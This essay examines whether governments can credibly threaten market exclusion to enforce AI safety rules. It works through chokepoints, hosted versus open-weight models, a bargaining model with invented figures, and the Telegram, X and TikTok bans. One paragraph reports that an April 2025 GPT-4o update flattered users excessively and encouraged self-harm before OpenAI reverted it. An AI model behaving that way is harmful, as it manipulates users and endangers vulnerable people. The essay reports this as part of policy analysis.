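# Is market exclusion a credible threat for enforcing AI safety rules?

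## What market exclusion is and when threatening it works

Market exclusion means barring a product or service from a jurisdiction by blocking it, ordering its withdrawal, or banning dealings with its supplier. It is harsher than the fines, inspections and lawsuits that governments mostly use to enforce rules on digital companies. Governments have long excluded gambling sites, messaging apps and social networks, and since 2023 some have also excluded artificial intelligence (AI) services.

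Proposals for regulating advanced AI have relied on market exclusion from early on. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that safety standards for the most capable models would need government enforcement, such as a supervisory authority that penalises violations or a licence that a developer must hold before deploying a model. A developer without the licence would have no lawful market. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators take general-purpose AI models off the market. These are models that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. There is no known case of regulators using this power.

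Market exclusion can be a larger penalty than a fine. A fine takes part of a company's profit, while exclusion can take nearly all the profit it makes in that country. But exclusion also hurts the country's residents, who lose a product they use, so the company may doubt that the government will go through with it. A threat is credible when the target believes the threatener will carry it out because doing so would serve the threatener's interests.

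### How a state shuts a product out

A government can rarely seize a foreign company's servers, so it cuts off access through chokepoints, which are intermediaries such as internet providers, app stores, cloud hosts and payment firms.

A network block is an order to internet providers to stop carrying traffic to a service. It needs no cooperation from the company, which makes it useful against companies with no local office. Users can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location by routing their traffic through another place. Removal from app stores requires Apple and Google to act instead. New users can no longer install the app from the store and existing users stop getting updates, but copies already on phones may keep working for a long time, and the website stays available.

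An order to the company itself can achieve more if the company has staff, assets or paying customers in the country to lose. The company then changes the product or geoblocks local users, which means it refuses to serve people who appear to be in that country. A ban on dealing with the company forbids cloud hosts from renting it servers, payment firms from processing its subscriptions, and businesses from buying from it. If the hosts and payment firms operate internationally, the ban can hurt the company well outside the country that issues it.

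Withdrawal is a company's choice to leave a market rather than comply. Users may not be able to tell withdrawal from a government order, since the company geoblocks them in both cases. The politics are different, though, because a company can leave to put pressure on the government.

It is also hard to verify that a company has obeyed an order. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how courts and agencies can halt AI systems, describes a 2024 order that barred a retailer from using facial recognition in its shops and on its online platforms for five years. The retailer had 45 days to delete the images it had collected for the system and any models derived from them, and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. According to *The Law of Stop*, verification is the central difficulty with such orders: an agency that supervises a firm for years may learn how to check compliance,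 but a court that issues a single deletion order may have neither the access nor the expertise. Anyone can check whether a website loads, but it is much harder to check whether a company has deleted a model or changed its safeguards as a rule demands.

For AI, cloud hosts look like the most useful chokepoint, because the largest models need specialised hardware that most users rent. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at the point where a model answers requests, and found that fifteen relied on technology already in commercial use. However, Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. The ratings also rest on evidence from large commercial providers, so they are weak evidence about models run on private machines.

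### Switching off a hosted model, recalling a downloaded one

How much a chokepoint achieves depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls or contracts for, and people reach it through an app, a website or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model and get answers back). With an open-weight model, others can download the weights, the numbers that make the model work, and run it themselves.

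The host of a model can still control how it is used after release. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalous activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke a user's access, or discontinue the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this with that copy. Its new owner can train it further for another purpose, remove the safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

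In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later in 2025 and that users were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing those copies.

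A state's order to the developer of a hosted model can end most of the model's use in the country, except by people using VPNs. The same order to the developer of an open-weight model can at most stop the official downloads. The state can also try to act through other companies. Download sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though existing copies remain. People who rent hardware to run downloaded weights also depend on a cloud host, which the state may be able to regulate. Some developers offer a model both ways, as DeepSeek does with its chatbot and downloadable weights, so banning the app leaves the weights available.

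### The regulatory game

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), describe the contest between a state and a technology company as a game in three steps. The state first decides whether to regulate conduct inside its borders. The company then complies, evades or withdraws. Evasion has a particular meaning here, namely moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the first country. In the third step the state either puts up with the evasion or escalates, typically by extending its law to conduct abroad. The players may go round several times before they settle into one of four local outcomes:

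- No local regulation, because the state thinks the technology harmless or thinks the policing of evasion would cost more than it gains.
- Locally compliant products, because evasion costs too much or because companies expect the state to close the loophole.
- A mix of compliance and evasion, which the state accepts because it cannot stop all of the evasion.
- Local withdrawal, because evasion is too expensive or companies expect the state to block it, and the rules are too onerous to live with.

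Whether the threat works depends heavily on how easily a company can evade exclusion. A carmaker would struggle to do so because customs officers can seize cars at a port. Digital services don't pass through ports, and online gambling companies have long served countries where their trade is illegal. Lancieri and colleagues also point to Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where the fair-use doctrine protected it, and offered the service to Europeans without incurring European copyright liability for the scanning.

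States have learned from such cases. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which covers American companies' data wherever it is stored. The EU wrote its AI Act to cover providers outside the Union from the beginning. Being based abroad therefore does not exempt a company from the AI Act, but the company can still try to avoid its rules in other ways. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) group the likely manoeuvres into three types. A company may try to place its system outside the Act's scope, inside one of its exemptions, or in a category of system, risk or operator with lighter obligations.

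Even so, Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, including among digital firms. They explain this partly by firms' knowledge of what the state could do in the third step. A power the state has never used can therefore determine what the company does in the second step. Companies can also threaten the state. Apple and Meta both held back AI models from Europe because of its regulatory climate, and Lancieri and colleagues class this with lobbying as a way of pushing back against the rules.

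### Two conditions for a threat to work

The game sets out the moves without pricing them. Two rough conditions do that for market exclusion. The company complies if

*compliance cost + cost of the precedent < chance of a ban × profit lost under a ban*

A company deciding whether to comply also has to consider the precedent, because other governments are watching, and if it rewrites its safeguards for one country, it may soon have to do so for twenty. If it is excluded instead, it would lose somewhat less than the full profit it earns in that country, since a few paying customers will find a way around the ban.

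The state carries out the ban if

*harm avoided, after leakage > users' losses + foreign retaliation − value of a reputation for firmness*

Leakage is the share of banned use that continues despite the ban. Retaliation could be tariffs or other pressure from the company's home government. The reputation term is what the state gains in later disputes by carrying out its threat in this one. T. Clifton Morgan, a political scientist at Rice University, told The New York Times (2022) that enforcing economic sanctions can make future threats more credible even when the sanctions miss their goal.

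In an invented example, with all figures in millions, a company earns 400 a year from a hosted model in some country. A ban would cut that by 90%, or 360. Complying would cost 60, and the precedent would cost another 100. The company complies only if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 160/360, or about 44%. Without the precedent, the threshold would be 60/360, or about 17%, so in this case most of the company's resistance comes from fear of what other governments would demand next.

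The state wants to prevent harm of 300, but 30% of the use would continue despite the ban, so the ban would prevent only 210. Users would lose 150, and retaliation would add a loss of 100. On those figures alone, the losses exceed the benefit by 40, so the state should carry out the ban only if its reputation for firmness is worth more than 40.

The chance of a ban in the first condition is the company's estimate of how likely the second condition is to hold. If the company could see every figure on the government's side, it would know whether a ban was coming. But it usually cannot see how much the government values its reputation for firmness. So the threat works if the company thinks there is more than a 44% chance that the government values that reputation at over 40.

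Small changes in the state's figures matter a lot. Every ten percentage points of leakage reduces the harm avoided by 30. Substitution, meaning users' move from the excluded product to another one, can reduce it even more. If the replacement is no safer and half of the avoided harm occurs there instead, the harm avoided falls from 210 to 105, and the ban makes sense only if the reputation is worth at least 145.

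Now suppose the developer gives the weights away. Its local profit is only 5, perhaps from support contracts, and leakage is 90% because people keep and share their copies. Everything else stays the same.

| Invented figures, in millions | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Most the company can lose from a ban | 360 | 5 |
| Compliance cost plus precedent | 160 | 160 |
| Chance of a ban needed for compliance | over 44% | no chance is high enough |
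| Harm avoided, after leakage | 210 | 30 |
| Users' losses plus retaliation | 250 | 250 |
| Reputation value needed for the ban to pay | over 40 | over 220 |

Both conditions fail for the open model. Even if a ban were certain, the company would accept it rather than spend 160 to protect 5. If anything, the 160 is too low, because one set of weights goes to the whole world and the developer cannot easily make a separate version for one country. A government that valued its reputation at 50 would ban the hosted model but not the open one.

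The 250 is too high, because users who keep their access lose very little, but correcting it does not make the ban worthwhile. If users' losses shrink in proportion to the use that actually stops, they fall from 150 to about 21, and the reputation must still be worth more than 91. The 90% leakage figure is more open to objection. If most people ran the model on rented hardware, and the state could make cloud hosts comply, leakage might be far lower. The state's condition could then hold, although the company's would still fail, and the ban would reduce harm without changing the developer's behavior.

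The conditions also don't explain why companies withdraw. In the example, a company that defies the state keeps 40 even if the ban is certain, while a company that withdraws keeps nothing, so no company would ever withdraw. But some do. Google and Meta, for example, left China rather than meet some of its regulatory requirements. Real threats must therefore usually include penalties besides the loss of the market, such as fines or the prosecution of local staff, or else the company must expect to gain from leaving, perhaps because users will blame the government.

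### The threats nobody had to carry out

Market exclusion is hard to judge by the bans on record, because governments do not carry out threats that work. Most recorded bans are therefore cases where the threat had already failed. Scholars of economic sanctions know this problem well.

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, explained the logic of sanctions between states. Sanctions hurt both sides, so if each side knows how the dispute will end, both do better to settle beforehand. The sender makes no threat if it sees that the target will not yield, and the target gives in if it sees that the sender means it. In the purest version of this model, every threat succeeds and nobody imposes sanctions. In practice, governments impose sanctions because they misjudge each other's resolve, cannot trust each other's promises, or are fighting over something they cannot divide.

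Unpublicised threats are hard to count. The standard data set at the time, which put the success rate of sanctions at 34%, included only five cases out of 116 that ended at the threat stage. Drezner instead studied American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, where a formal procedure records each threat. Of 195 such episodes, 135 ended without sanctions. The United States won significant concessions in 66.7% of those, compared with 41.7% of the episodes in which it imposed sanctions. The gap was very clear for environmental rules (92% against 53%) and less clear for trade (56% against 33%), where it fell just short of statistical significance even at the 10% level.

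Threats look less effective in larger data sets. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, collected 1,412 cases from around the world. If negotiated settlements count as successes, 576 of these cases succeeded, and 45% of those successes came before any sanction was in place. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, examined 625 threats from these data and found that only 21.4% made the target give way, in part or in full, before the sender imposed anything. The success rate for imposed sanctions was higher, at 32.6%.

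Drezner's 66.7% is higher than the 21.4% partly because it leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions, while the 21.4% includes them. Counting both sets of cases the same way brings the two rates closer together.

| | Drezner | Morgan and Kobayashi |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 195 | 625 |
| Worked before any sanction, as a share of all threats | 46% | 21% |
| Worked, as a share of threats never carried out | 67% | 39% |
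| Worked after imposition, as a share of imposed sanctions | 42% | 33% |
| Worked at either stage, as a share of all threats | 59% | 36% |
| Carried out, as a share of threats that had not worked | 57% | 58% |

In both sets, counting only imposed sanctions would miss more than half of the successes and understate the success rate. The size of the error is much less certain, at 17 percentage points in the American regulatory disputes (42% instead of 59% in the full record) and about 4 in the worldwide data. However, Drezner grants that governments may not make threats they expect to fail, which would make threats look more effective than they are.

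The last row bears on credibility because it shows that senders carried out somewhat under three in five of the threats that had not worked. In the rest, they dropped the matter or settled for less than they had asked for. In the invented example, a company that used this rate as its estimate of the chance of a ban would comply, because the rate is above the 44% threshold. However, threats between states are only a loose guide to threats by states against companies.

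Morgan and Kobayashi doubt that bargaining explains the results at all. If it did, threats should work better when the issue matters a lot to the sender, but in their data, threats over security issues, which they took to matter most, worked less often. They propose instead that sanctions depend on firms. When a government passes a law, the firms it binds look for ways around it or find new partners. The target then faces something closer to a one-time cost than a continuing one, and once it has borne that cost, it has little reason to give in.

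Market exclusion targets a firm directly, so it skips one link in that chain. But it still relies on other firms as chokepoints, and a block that internet providers enforce half-heartedly puts little pressure on anyone. Exclusion also loses force as people adjust. Once users have settled on a substitute, the company has lost many of them whether or not it complies, so the threat is probably strongest before the ban begins and in the first months after it.

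## Russia's block of Telegram and Brazil's block of X

In April 2018 Russia blocked Telegram, a messaging app, because the company would not hand over encryption keys. Russia lifted the block two years later without getting the keys. By then Telegram had about twice as many Russian users. In August 2024 Brazil blocked X, formerly Twitter, because the company would not suspend certain accounts or keep a legal representative in the country. X complied in about three weeks. Russia has since blocked Telegram again with far better equipment, which helps show how much the blocking technology matters.

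### Russia's first attempt, 2018 to 2020

Pavel Durov, who founded Telegram with his brother, had clashed with the Russian state before. He had to sell his stake in the social network VKontakte in 2014 after refusing to give the security service, the FSB, information on activists and opposition politicians, according to *Why Did Messaging App Telegram Fall From Grace in Russia?* (Kolomychenko, 2026).

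*The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021) reconstructs Telegram's dispute with the Russian government from 23 interviews with engineers, internet providers, journalists and activists. In July 2017 the FSB demanded the keys to all messages on Telegram, citing a 2016 anti-terrorism law. Telegram answered that it could not comply, because in its "secret chats" the users' own devices generate the keys and the company never holds them. Ordinary Telegram chats lack this protection, so the argument covered only part of the demand. Telegram had cooperated in other ways, and by June 2017 it had deleted almost 5,000 chats and channels that terrorist groups allegedly ran. But it would not give up the keys, even after a fine of 800,000 rubles, then about $14,000. A Moscow court ordered the block on 13 April 2018, and the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, began it three days later.

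Roskomnadzor gave internet providers a blocklist of IP addresses. Telegram rented addresses from Amazon and Google and replaced them when they stopped working, mostly without users having to do anything. Roskomnadzor then began blocking whole ranges of cloud addresses, about 18 million in the first ten days. Leonid Evdokimov, an engineer who analysed the list, found that Telegram was using only 18 of the three million blocked Amazon addresses.

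The other blocked addresses belonged to other people, so Russians had trouble reaching YouTube and Google Translate, and the Russian companies Yandex and VKontakte had outages. Roskomnadzor's hotline received more than 46,000 complaints. One property company estimated its losses at about five million rubles after ten days without its website, and about 150 organisations filed complaints over the damage. Telegram kept working, sometimes without any circumvention tool, because many small internet providers refused to block it or only pretended to.

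Even some senior Russian officials criticised the ban on Telegram. A blog of the Kennan Institute, a research centre on Russia and its neighbours, listed a deputy speaker of parliament, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman and the president's internet adviser among the critics. Officials also went on using the app. Fortune (2020) reported that Telegram's Russian audience doubled to 30 million during the block. The figure comes from Telegram, and the app might have grown as fast without a ban, but the block evidently kept almost no one from using it.

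Roskomnadzor lifted the block on 18 June 2020, praising Durov's readiness to counter terrorism and extremism. *Durov on Telegram unblocking in Russia* (Interfax, 2020) cites a source in the Russian authorities who said that Telegram had not supplied encryption keys but had cooperated on particular terrorism and extremism inquiries. This was not much of a victory for the state, which could have had roughly the same settlement a year and a half earlier. Fortune pointed out that Durov had offered in late 2018 to give the authorities terrorist suspects' IP addresses and phone numbers.

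### Russia's second attempt, since 2025

After the 2018 block failed, Russia passed a "sovereign internet" law, which took effect in November 2019. It made every telecommunications operator install filtering equipment, known by the Russian initials TSPU, that Roskomnadzor controls centrally (Meduza, *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet censorship*, 2026). This removed two weaknesses of the 2018 block: small providers could no longer quietly ignore an order, and the equipment inspects the traffic itself, so it can identify an app by the pattern of its data even when the app changes its address.

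Russia can also slow a service down without cutting it off. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes how researchers detected this in an earlier episode. From eight points in Russia, they replayed recorded traffic of the kind they suspected Russia was slowing, then replayed it with the bits flipped so that the filter would not recognise it. At seven of the eight points, the unaltered traffic ran at 130 to 150 kilobits per second, too slow for most pictures and video.

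Russia used the new equipment against Telegram in stages. It blocked voice and video calls in August 2025, made access intermittent in some regions from October, and slowed the app nationwide in February 2026. A court also fined Telegram about 11 million rubles ($142,400) for failing to remove extremist content, DW reported. By mid-March the app no longer worked for most users without a VPN. The success rate for attempts to reach Telegram without a VPN fell to 5% in the first ten days of April, according to *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW.

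Many users stayed on Telegram, but they used it much less. In December 2025 it had 93 million monthly users and 74 million daily users, according to figures from the audience-measurement company Mediascope cited in bne IntelliNews' *Move to block Telegram is a major escalation of Russia's digital crackdown*. By June 2026 the monthly audience was 75.7 million, according to Meduza's *Kommersant: foreign messaging app audience in Russia grew 26%* (2026). The daily audience fell much further, to 40.2 million in May, down 49.3% since January, according to www1.ru's *Russians spend less time online* (2026). Leakage was therefore about 80% by monthly users and about 50% by daily users. The daily figure seems the better guide to how much a messaging app has lost, since people need to be on it when others write to them.

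Durov gave a much higher number in early April, saying that 65 million Russians were using Telegram every day through VPNs (Meduza, *Telegram founder says 65 million Russians use app daily via VPN*, 2026). The two numbers need not conflict, because another round of slowing began at the end of April. Meduza's *Russia has been blocking Telegram for months* (2026) reported that Russian channels lost roughly half their audiences in this round, and that people were leaving even though VPNs still worked, because the app had become too cumbersome for everyday use. A block can drive most casual users away by making an app annoying to use every day, even if they can still get around it.

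Russia's block of Telegram hurt pro-government channels more than the opposition channels that the state presumably most wanted to silence. OSW cites data from the newspaper Novaya Gazeta showing that in the second half of March, pro-government channels lost about 40% of their views. Opposition channels lost only 17%, because their readers already had VPNs.

Many users moved to Max, a messenger from the Russian company VK. The state has required manufacturers to preinstall it on every phone sold in Russia and has made people use it to access some public services. In April OSW judged that Max had failed to win people over, partly because they feared surveillance, but by June Mediascope counted 86.2 million monthly users, more than Telegram had. Other Russians switched to foreign apps the state had not yet blocked. The Turkish messenger BiP more than doubled its Russian audience in three months,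 to 4.3 million, and the American app imo had 12.2 million.

The second block has been a burden on the Russian state. Its budget for the next three years sets aside 60 billion rubles, very roughly $770 million, for traffic filtering. The state has also pressed more than 20 large websites, including banks and online shops, to turn away customers who use VPNs. In a survey by the main business lobby, 85% of companies called the effects of internet restrictions in general "critical" or "significant". The state pollster's measure of support for Vladimir Putin's policies fell from 75.1% in January 2026 to 67.8% in early April. OSW blames the restrictions for part of the fall, though a worsening economy surely contributed. The state has not backed down, and at the end of July, RFE/RL's *Russia Designates Telegram Founder Pavel Durov As A 'Terrorist'* reported a further step against the company's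 owner.

Durov promised to make Telegram's traffic harder to detect, and the company kept adapting the app. On the evidence so far, the new filters have about halved Telegram's daily use in Russia but have not made the company comply.

### Brazil, August to October 2024

In Brazil, Supreme Federal Court justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to suspend accounts, most of them belonging to supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro, while leading investigations into disinformation and attacks on democratic institutions. In April 2024 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that X would lift such restrictions. He wrote that the company would probably lose all its revenue in Brazil and have to close its office there, but that principles mattered more than profit.

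On 17 August X closed its office in Brazil, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. This left the court with nobody in the country to hold responsible. On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. X did not, and on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block the site until X obeyed the court's orders, paid its fines and appointed a representative. A panel of five justices unanimously upheld the decision on 2 September.

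Moraes added two less usual measures to the network block. He set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for any person or business that used a VPN to reach X, and he told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, though he dropped the app store order within hours. The fine threatened VPN users, whereas Russia had targeted the VPN services. Moraes later authorised the federal police to identify people who were still posting on X.

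The other measure was aimed at Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. X owed 18.35 million reais in fines, more than the court could find in its Brazilian accounts. Moraes reasoned that Musk's companies formed a single economic group and froze Starlink's accounts to cover the debt. Musk objected that SpaceX had different shareholders, who were being punished for something X had done. This objection is serious because the separation between companies is a basic protection for investors, and a court that sets it aside in a dispute about speech gives foreign investors reason to worry. But the freeze gave Brazil leverage over a business that had roughly a quarter of a million local customers and could lose its licence. Starlink, which as an internet provider also had to block X, at first said it would not do so while its accounts were frozen, but reversed that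 position on 3 September.

On 13 September the court took the 18.35 million reais from the two companies' accounts, about 11 million of it from Starlink, and unfroze the accounts. Five days later X was working again for many Brazilians. The company had moved its traffic to Cloudflare, a network that carries traffic for many websites, while internet providers were still blocking X's old addresses. The providers could not block Cloudflare's addresses without cutting off unrelated sites, including those of banks and public bodies.

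Russia had failed to solve this problem in 2018, but Brazil solved it in about a day. Cloudflare helped the Brazilian telecommunications regulator separate X's traffic from other sites' traffic, and internet providers restored the block. X said its return was inadvertent. Moraes treated it as defiance and set a fine of five million reais for each day that access continued.

X then gave in. By 20 September it had named a legal representative and begun suspending the accounts the court had listed. Its fines came to about 28.6 million reais, or a little over $5 million: the original 18.35 million, 10 million for two days of renewed access, and 300,000 imposed on the representative. X sent the money to the wrong bank, which delayed its return by some days. Moraes restored access on 8 October, 39 days after he had ordered the block.

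There is less evidence about what users did during those 39 days than there is for Russia. Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPN services, found that searches for VPNs in Brazil jumped as the block began, to more than ten times their average over the preceding four weeks. But many people may have searched, read about the daily fine, and decided not to use a VPN.

Migration to other networks is easier to see. Bluesky, a smaller network much like X, said that it gained 2.6 million users in about a week and that more than 85% of them were Brazilian. X had more than 20 million users in Brazil, so Bluesky gained about one Brazilian account for every ten of them. *A Blue Start* (2025), a data set on the growth of Bluesky's network, shows a spike in both new accounts and follows at the date of the ban. The follows matter more because they mean that people were rebuilding their circles on Bluesky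 and would have less reason to return to X. Threads, Meta's rival to X, also rose in the Brazilian app charts, but there is no comparable public count of its new Brazilian users.

### Why X gave way and Telegram did not

| | Russia, 2018–2020 | Brazil, 2024 | Russia, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Encryption keys | Suspend accounts, name a representative, pay fines | Protect data, curb fraud, remove banned content |
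| What the state could reach | Very little | Bank accounts of X and Starlink | Sales of subscriptions and advertising |
| Method of blocking | Lists of addresses | Lists of addresses, fines for VPN use | Central inspection of traffic |
| Effect on use | Audience doubled | Some migration, not well measured | Daily use roughly halved |
| Result | Block lifted without the keys | X complied | No settlement |

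Brazil's advantage over Russia was cooperation, not better filtering. Its internet providers carried out the order, Cloudflare helped, and X made little effort to keep Brazilian users connected, so Brazil won with the same kind of address list that had failed in Russia in 2018. Telegram had built evasion into its app and put its engineers to work on it for two years. In its second attempt, Russia has some of the most capable filtering equipment in the world, and Telegram still has not complied. A state can therefore block a company with ordinary filters unless the company is determined to get around them, in which case the state needs very good ones.

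Seizable assets are a more promising explanation, but the timing does not fit neatly. Starlink agreed to block X within days of having its accounts frozen. X held out through the whole freeze and gave in a week after the court released the money. But the court had just announced a fine of five million reais a day, and the seizure had shown that it would collect from Starlink if X did not pay. The seizure may have mattered mainly because it made later fines credible. Russia had no comparable leverage in 2018, when it could fine Telegram $14,000 and had no related company to collect from.

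Lost advertising probably mattered too. X earns most of its revenue from advertising, that revenue had fallen since Musk bought the company, and Brazil was one of its larger markets. Telegram sold no advertising in 2018, so a block cost it very little as long as its users stayed. By 2026 it had Russian income to lose but still refused, perhaps partly because advertisers have been slow to leave. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, in *Two-thirds of advertisers will keep Telegram a priority until the end of the year* (2026), reported that labelled advertising posts on Telegram averaged 1.13 million a month in the first half of 2026, 2% more than in 2025, although much of the money from these posts goes to channel owners, not Telegram.

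The difference between the two demands seems to explain better than any other factor why X complied and Telegram refused. X could suspend some accounts in one country and restore them later if the court changed its mind. It had already obeyed similar orders in Brazil and elsewhere. Handing over encryption keys would have meant redesigning Telegram's secret chats, and users everywhere would have known that the company could read them. Complying and setting a precedent therefore did little harm to X, but would have done great harm to Telegram. Musk's statements of principle in April did not predict what X did in September. Telegram's record also suggests that the type of demand mattered, since the company deleted channels and offered suspects' details but refused to hand over the keys.

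Russia's demands since 2025 look milder, which would be a problem for the argument if Telegram could have ended the block by meeting them. In a statement quoted by The Insider, Roskomnadzor said it might lift the restrictions if the violations stopped. But Durov says the aim is to force Russians onto another app, meaning Max, and Kolomychenko largely agrees. She notes that officials' rhetoric about Telegram changed overnight after Max appeared in early 2025, and concludes that concessions to the Kremlin guarantee nothing.

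If she is right, the second block was hardly a threat. A threat includes a promise to leave the company alone if it complies. A company that expects to lose the market either way gains nothing by complying. Brazil's court was harsh, but it listed what X had to do and restored access when X had done it. The condition for a company to comply assumed that compliance would remove the danger of a ban, so that assumption should be added to the condition as a requirement.

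Three episodes are too few to show how much each factor contributed, especially since several coincided in Brazil, which made a modest demand of a company with revenue to lose and could target an affiliate's bank accounts. But they make it doubtful that better filtering alone would have been enough.

### The American response

After Brazil's success, the United States announced a tariff against it, partly over its treatment of American social media platforms. On 9 July 2025 President Donald Trump wrote to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, announcing a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. Trump first objected to the prosecution of Bolsonaro, whom Brazil was trying for plotting a coup after losing the 2022 election, and called it a witch hunt. He then complained that Brazil had issued secret censorship orders to American platforms and threatened them with fines and eviction from the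 Brazilian market. He also complained of a trade deficit with Brazil, although the United States had a surplus.

The executive order of 30 July, which put most of the tariff into effect, discussed the platforms at greater length. It accused Moraes of ordering American companies to remove political critics, fining the companies that refused and suspending them in Brazil. It objected to penalties including asset freezes and complete exclusion from the Brazilian market, which fairly describes what had happened to X and Starlink. But much of its argument concerned Bolsonaro, and X was not the only platform involved, since Moraes had blocked Rumble, an American video site, in a similar dispute in February 2025.

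On the same day, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Moraes under a programme for human rights abusers, freezing any assets he held in the United States and barring Americans from dealing with him. The Treasury mainly accused him of arbitrary detention and suppressing free expression, and said his targets included American social media companies. In September, after the court convicted Bolsonaro, the Treasury extended the sanctions to Moraes's wife.

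The official texts cite Brazil's treatment of American platforms repeatedly and in some detail, but always alongside Bolsonaro's trial. It seems very unlikely that the X ban alone would have brought a 50% tariff. The measures came nine months after the ban ended, and President Trump, who imposed them, had not been in office during the ban and had since fallen out publicly with Musk. The United States has also pressed the EU over its digital rules, which suggests that the complaint about platforms was more than a pretext, but in Brazil's case it looks like the lesser motive.

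Most of the measures did not last. The July order exempted nearly 700 products from the start, including aircraft parts and orange juice. In November 2025 Trump removed the extra tariff from beef, coffee and other farm goods, citing progress in talks with Lula. In December the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Moraes and his wife, soon after Brazil's lower house passed a bill to shorten the sentences of Bolsonaro and others. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariff did not authorise tariffs. The ruling did not affect a separate investigation into Brazil's practices on digital trade, payment services, ethanol and deforestation, which the US Trade Representative had opened in July 2025 under a different law.

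Brazil conceded little in return on the points the United States had raised. Its court still convicted Bolsonaro and did not undo its orders to the platforms. In the condition under which a state carries out a ban, the episode mostly affects the term for foreign retaliation, which Moraes could hardly have estimated in August 2024. A government now considering whether to exclude an American company has a precedent. The retaliation against Brazil was large, came late and was mixed up with other disputes, and the United States withdrew much of it within five months.

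## The TikTok bans and Nepal's social media ban

A government that bans a popular app can face a backlash from its own citizens and from abroad. India banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned short-video app, in June 2020, when about 200 million Indians used it, and the ban did its government almost no political harm. The United States passed a law against TikTok in 2024 and then went a year without enforcing it. Nepal blocked 26 platforms in September 2025, and its prime minister resigned five days later.

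### The American law of 2024

Chinese laws can compel TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to give the government data. American officials worried that China could get data this way, and that it could use TikTok's recommendation algorithm to influence what Americans saw. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) recounts a dispute that was already several years old when Congress acted. In August 2020 President Trump tried to use an emergency law to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, but federal courts stopped him because the law did not give him that power. He also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance sued, and in 2021 and 2022 it negotiated with the Biden administration over safeguards that would make a sale unnecessary.

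Under ByteDance's offer, Project Texas, the American cloud company Oracle would have stored American users' data and inspected TikTok's source code, and a separate American subsidiary would have moderated content. TikTok estimated that the plan would cost about $1.5 billion to set up and half that each year to run, according to *Five Takeaways from the TikTok Deal* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Officials decided the plan was not enough, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law to force a sale.

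The law targeted the companies TikTok relied on to reach users. It prohibited app stores from distributing or updating TikTok in the United States and hosting companies from keeping it running there (*Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, US Code). Users faced no penalty, but a company that broke the law could owe up to $5,000 for each user who reached TikTok as a result. *Lessons Learned From the TikTok Saga* (Rozenshtein, 2025) puts the maximum at $850 billion, based on 170 million American users.

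Fines that large should work even if companies think enforcement is very unlikely. Suppose an app store earned $10 a year from each TikTok user. By carrying the app, it would risk a $5,000 fine for each user to gain that $10, so it should obey if it thought the chance of being fined was above 0.2%. Unlike Telegram in Russia, app stores and hosts also had no principle of their own at stake and no precedent to fear.

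ByteDance could lift the prohibition at any time through a "qualified divestiture", which the president had to approve. The sale had to end Chinese control, which the law defined to include any stake of 20% or more. It also had to rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. The president could delay the prohibition once, for up to 90 days, and only after certifying to Congress that there was a prospective buyer and that binding agreements were in place.

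Congress gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok, which set the deadline at 19 January 2025, the day before a new president took office. *House Report 118-417* describes an earlier bill that allowed only 180 days. Counted from the same start date, that would have put the deadline in October 2024, before the presidential election.

### A year without enforcement

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The justices accepted that effectively banning a platform of that size burdened its users' speech. But they found that the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China was unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok and justified the law.

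By then the politicians who had wanted the law were backing away from it. The day before the ruling, the Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to its successor. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for more time to avoid disrupting the livelihoods of "so many influencers". The House had passed the law by 360 votes to 58 only nine months earlier. Public support for a ban had also fallen, from 50% of American adults in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center.

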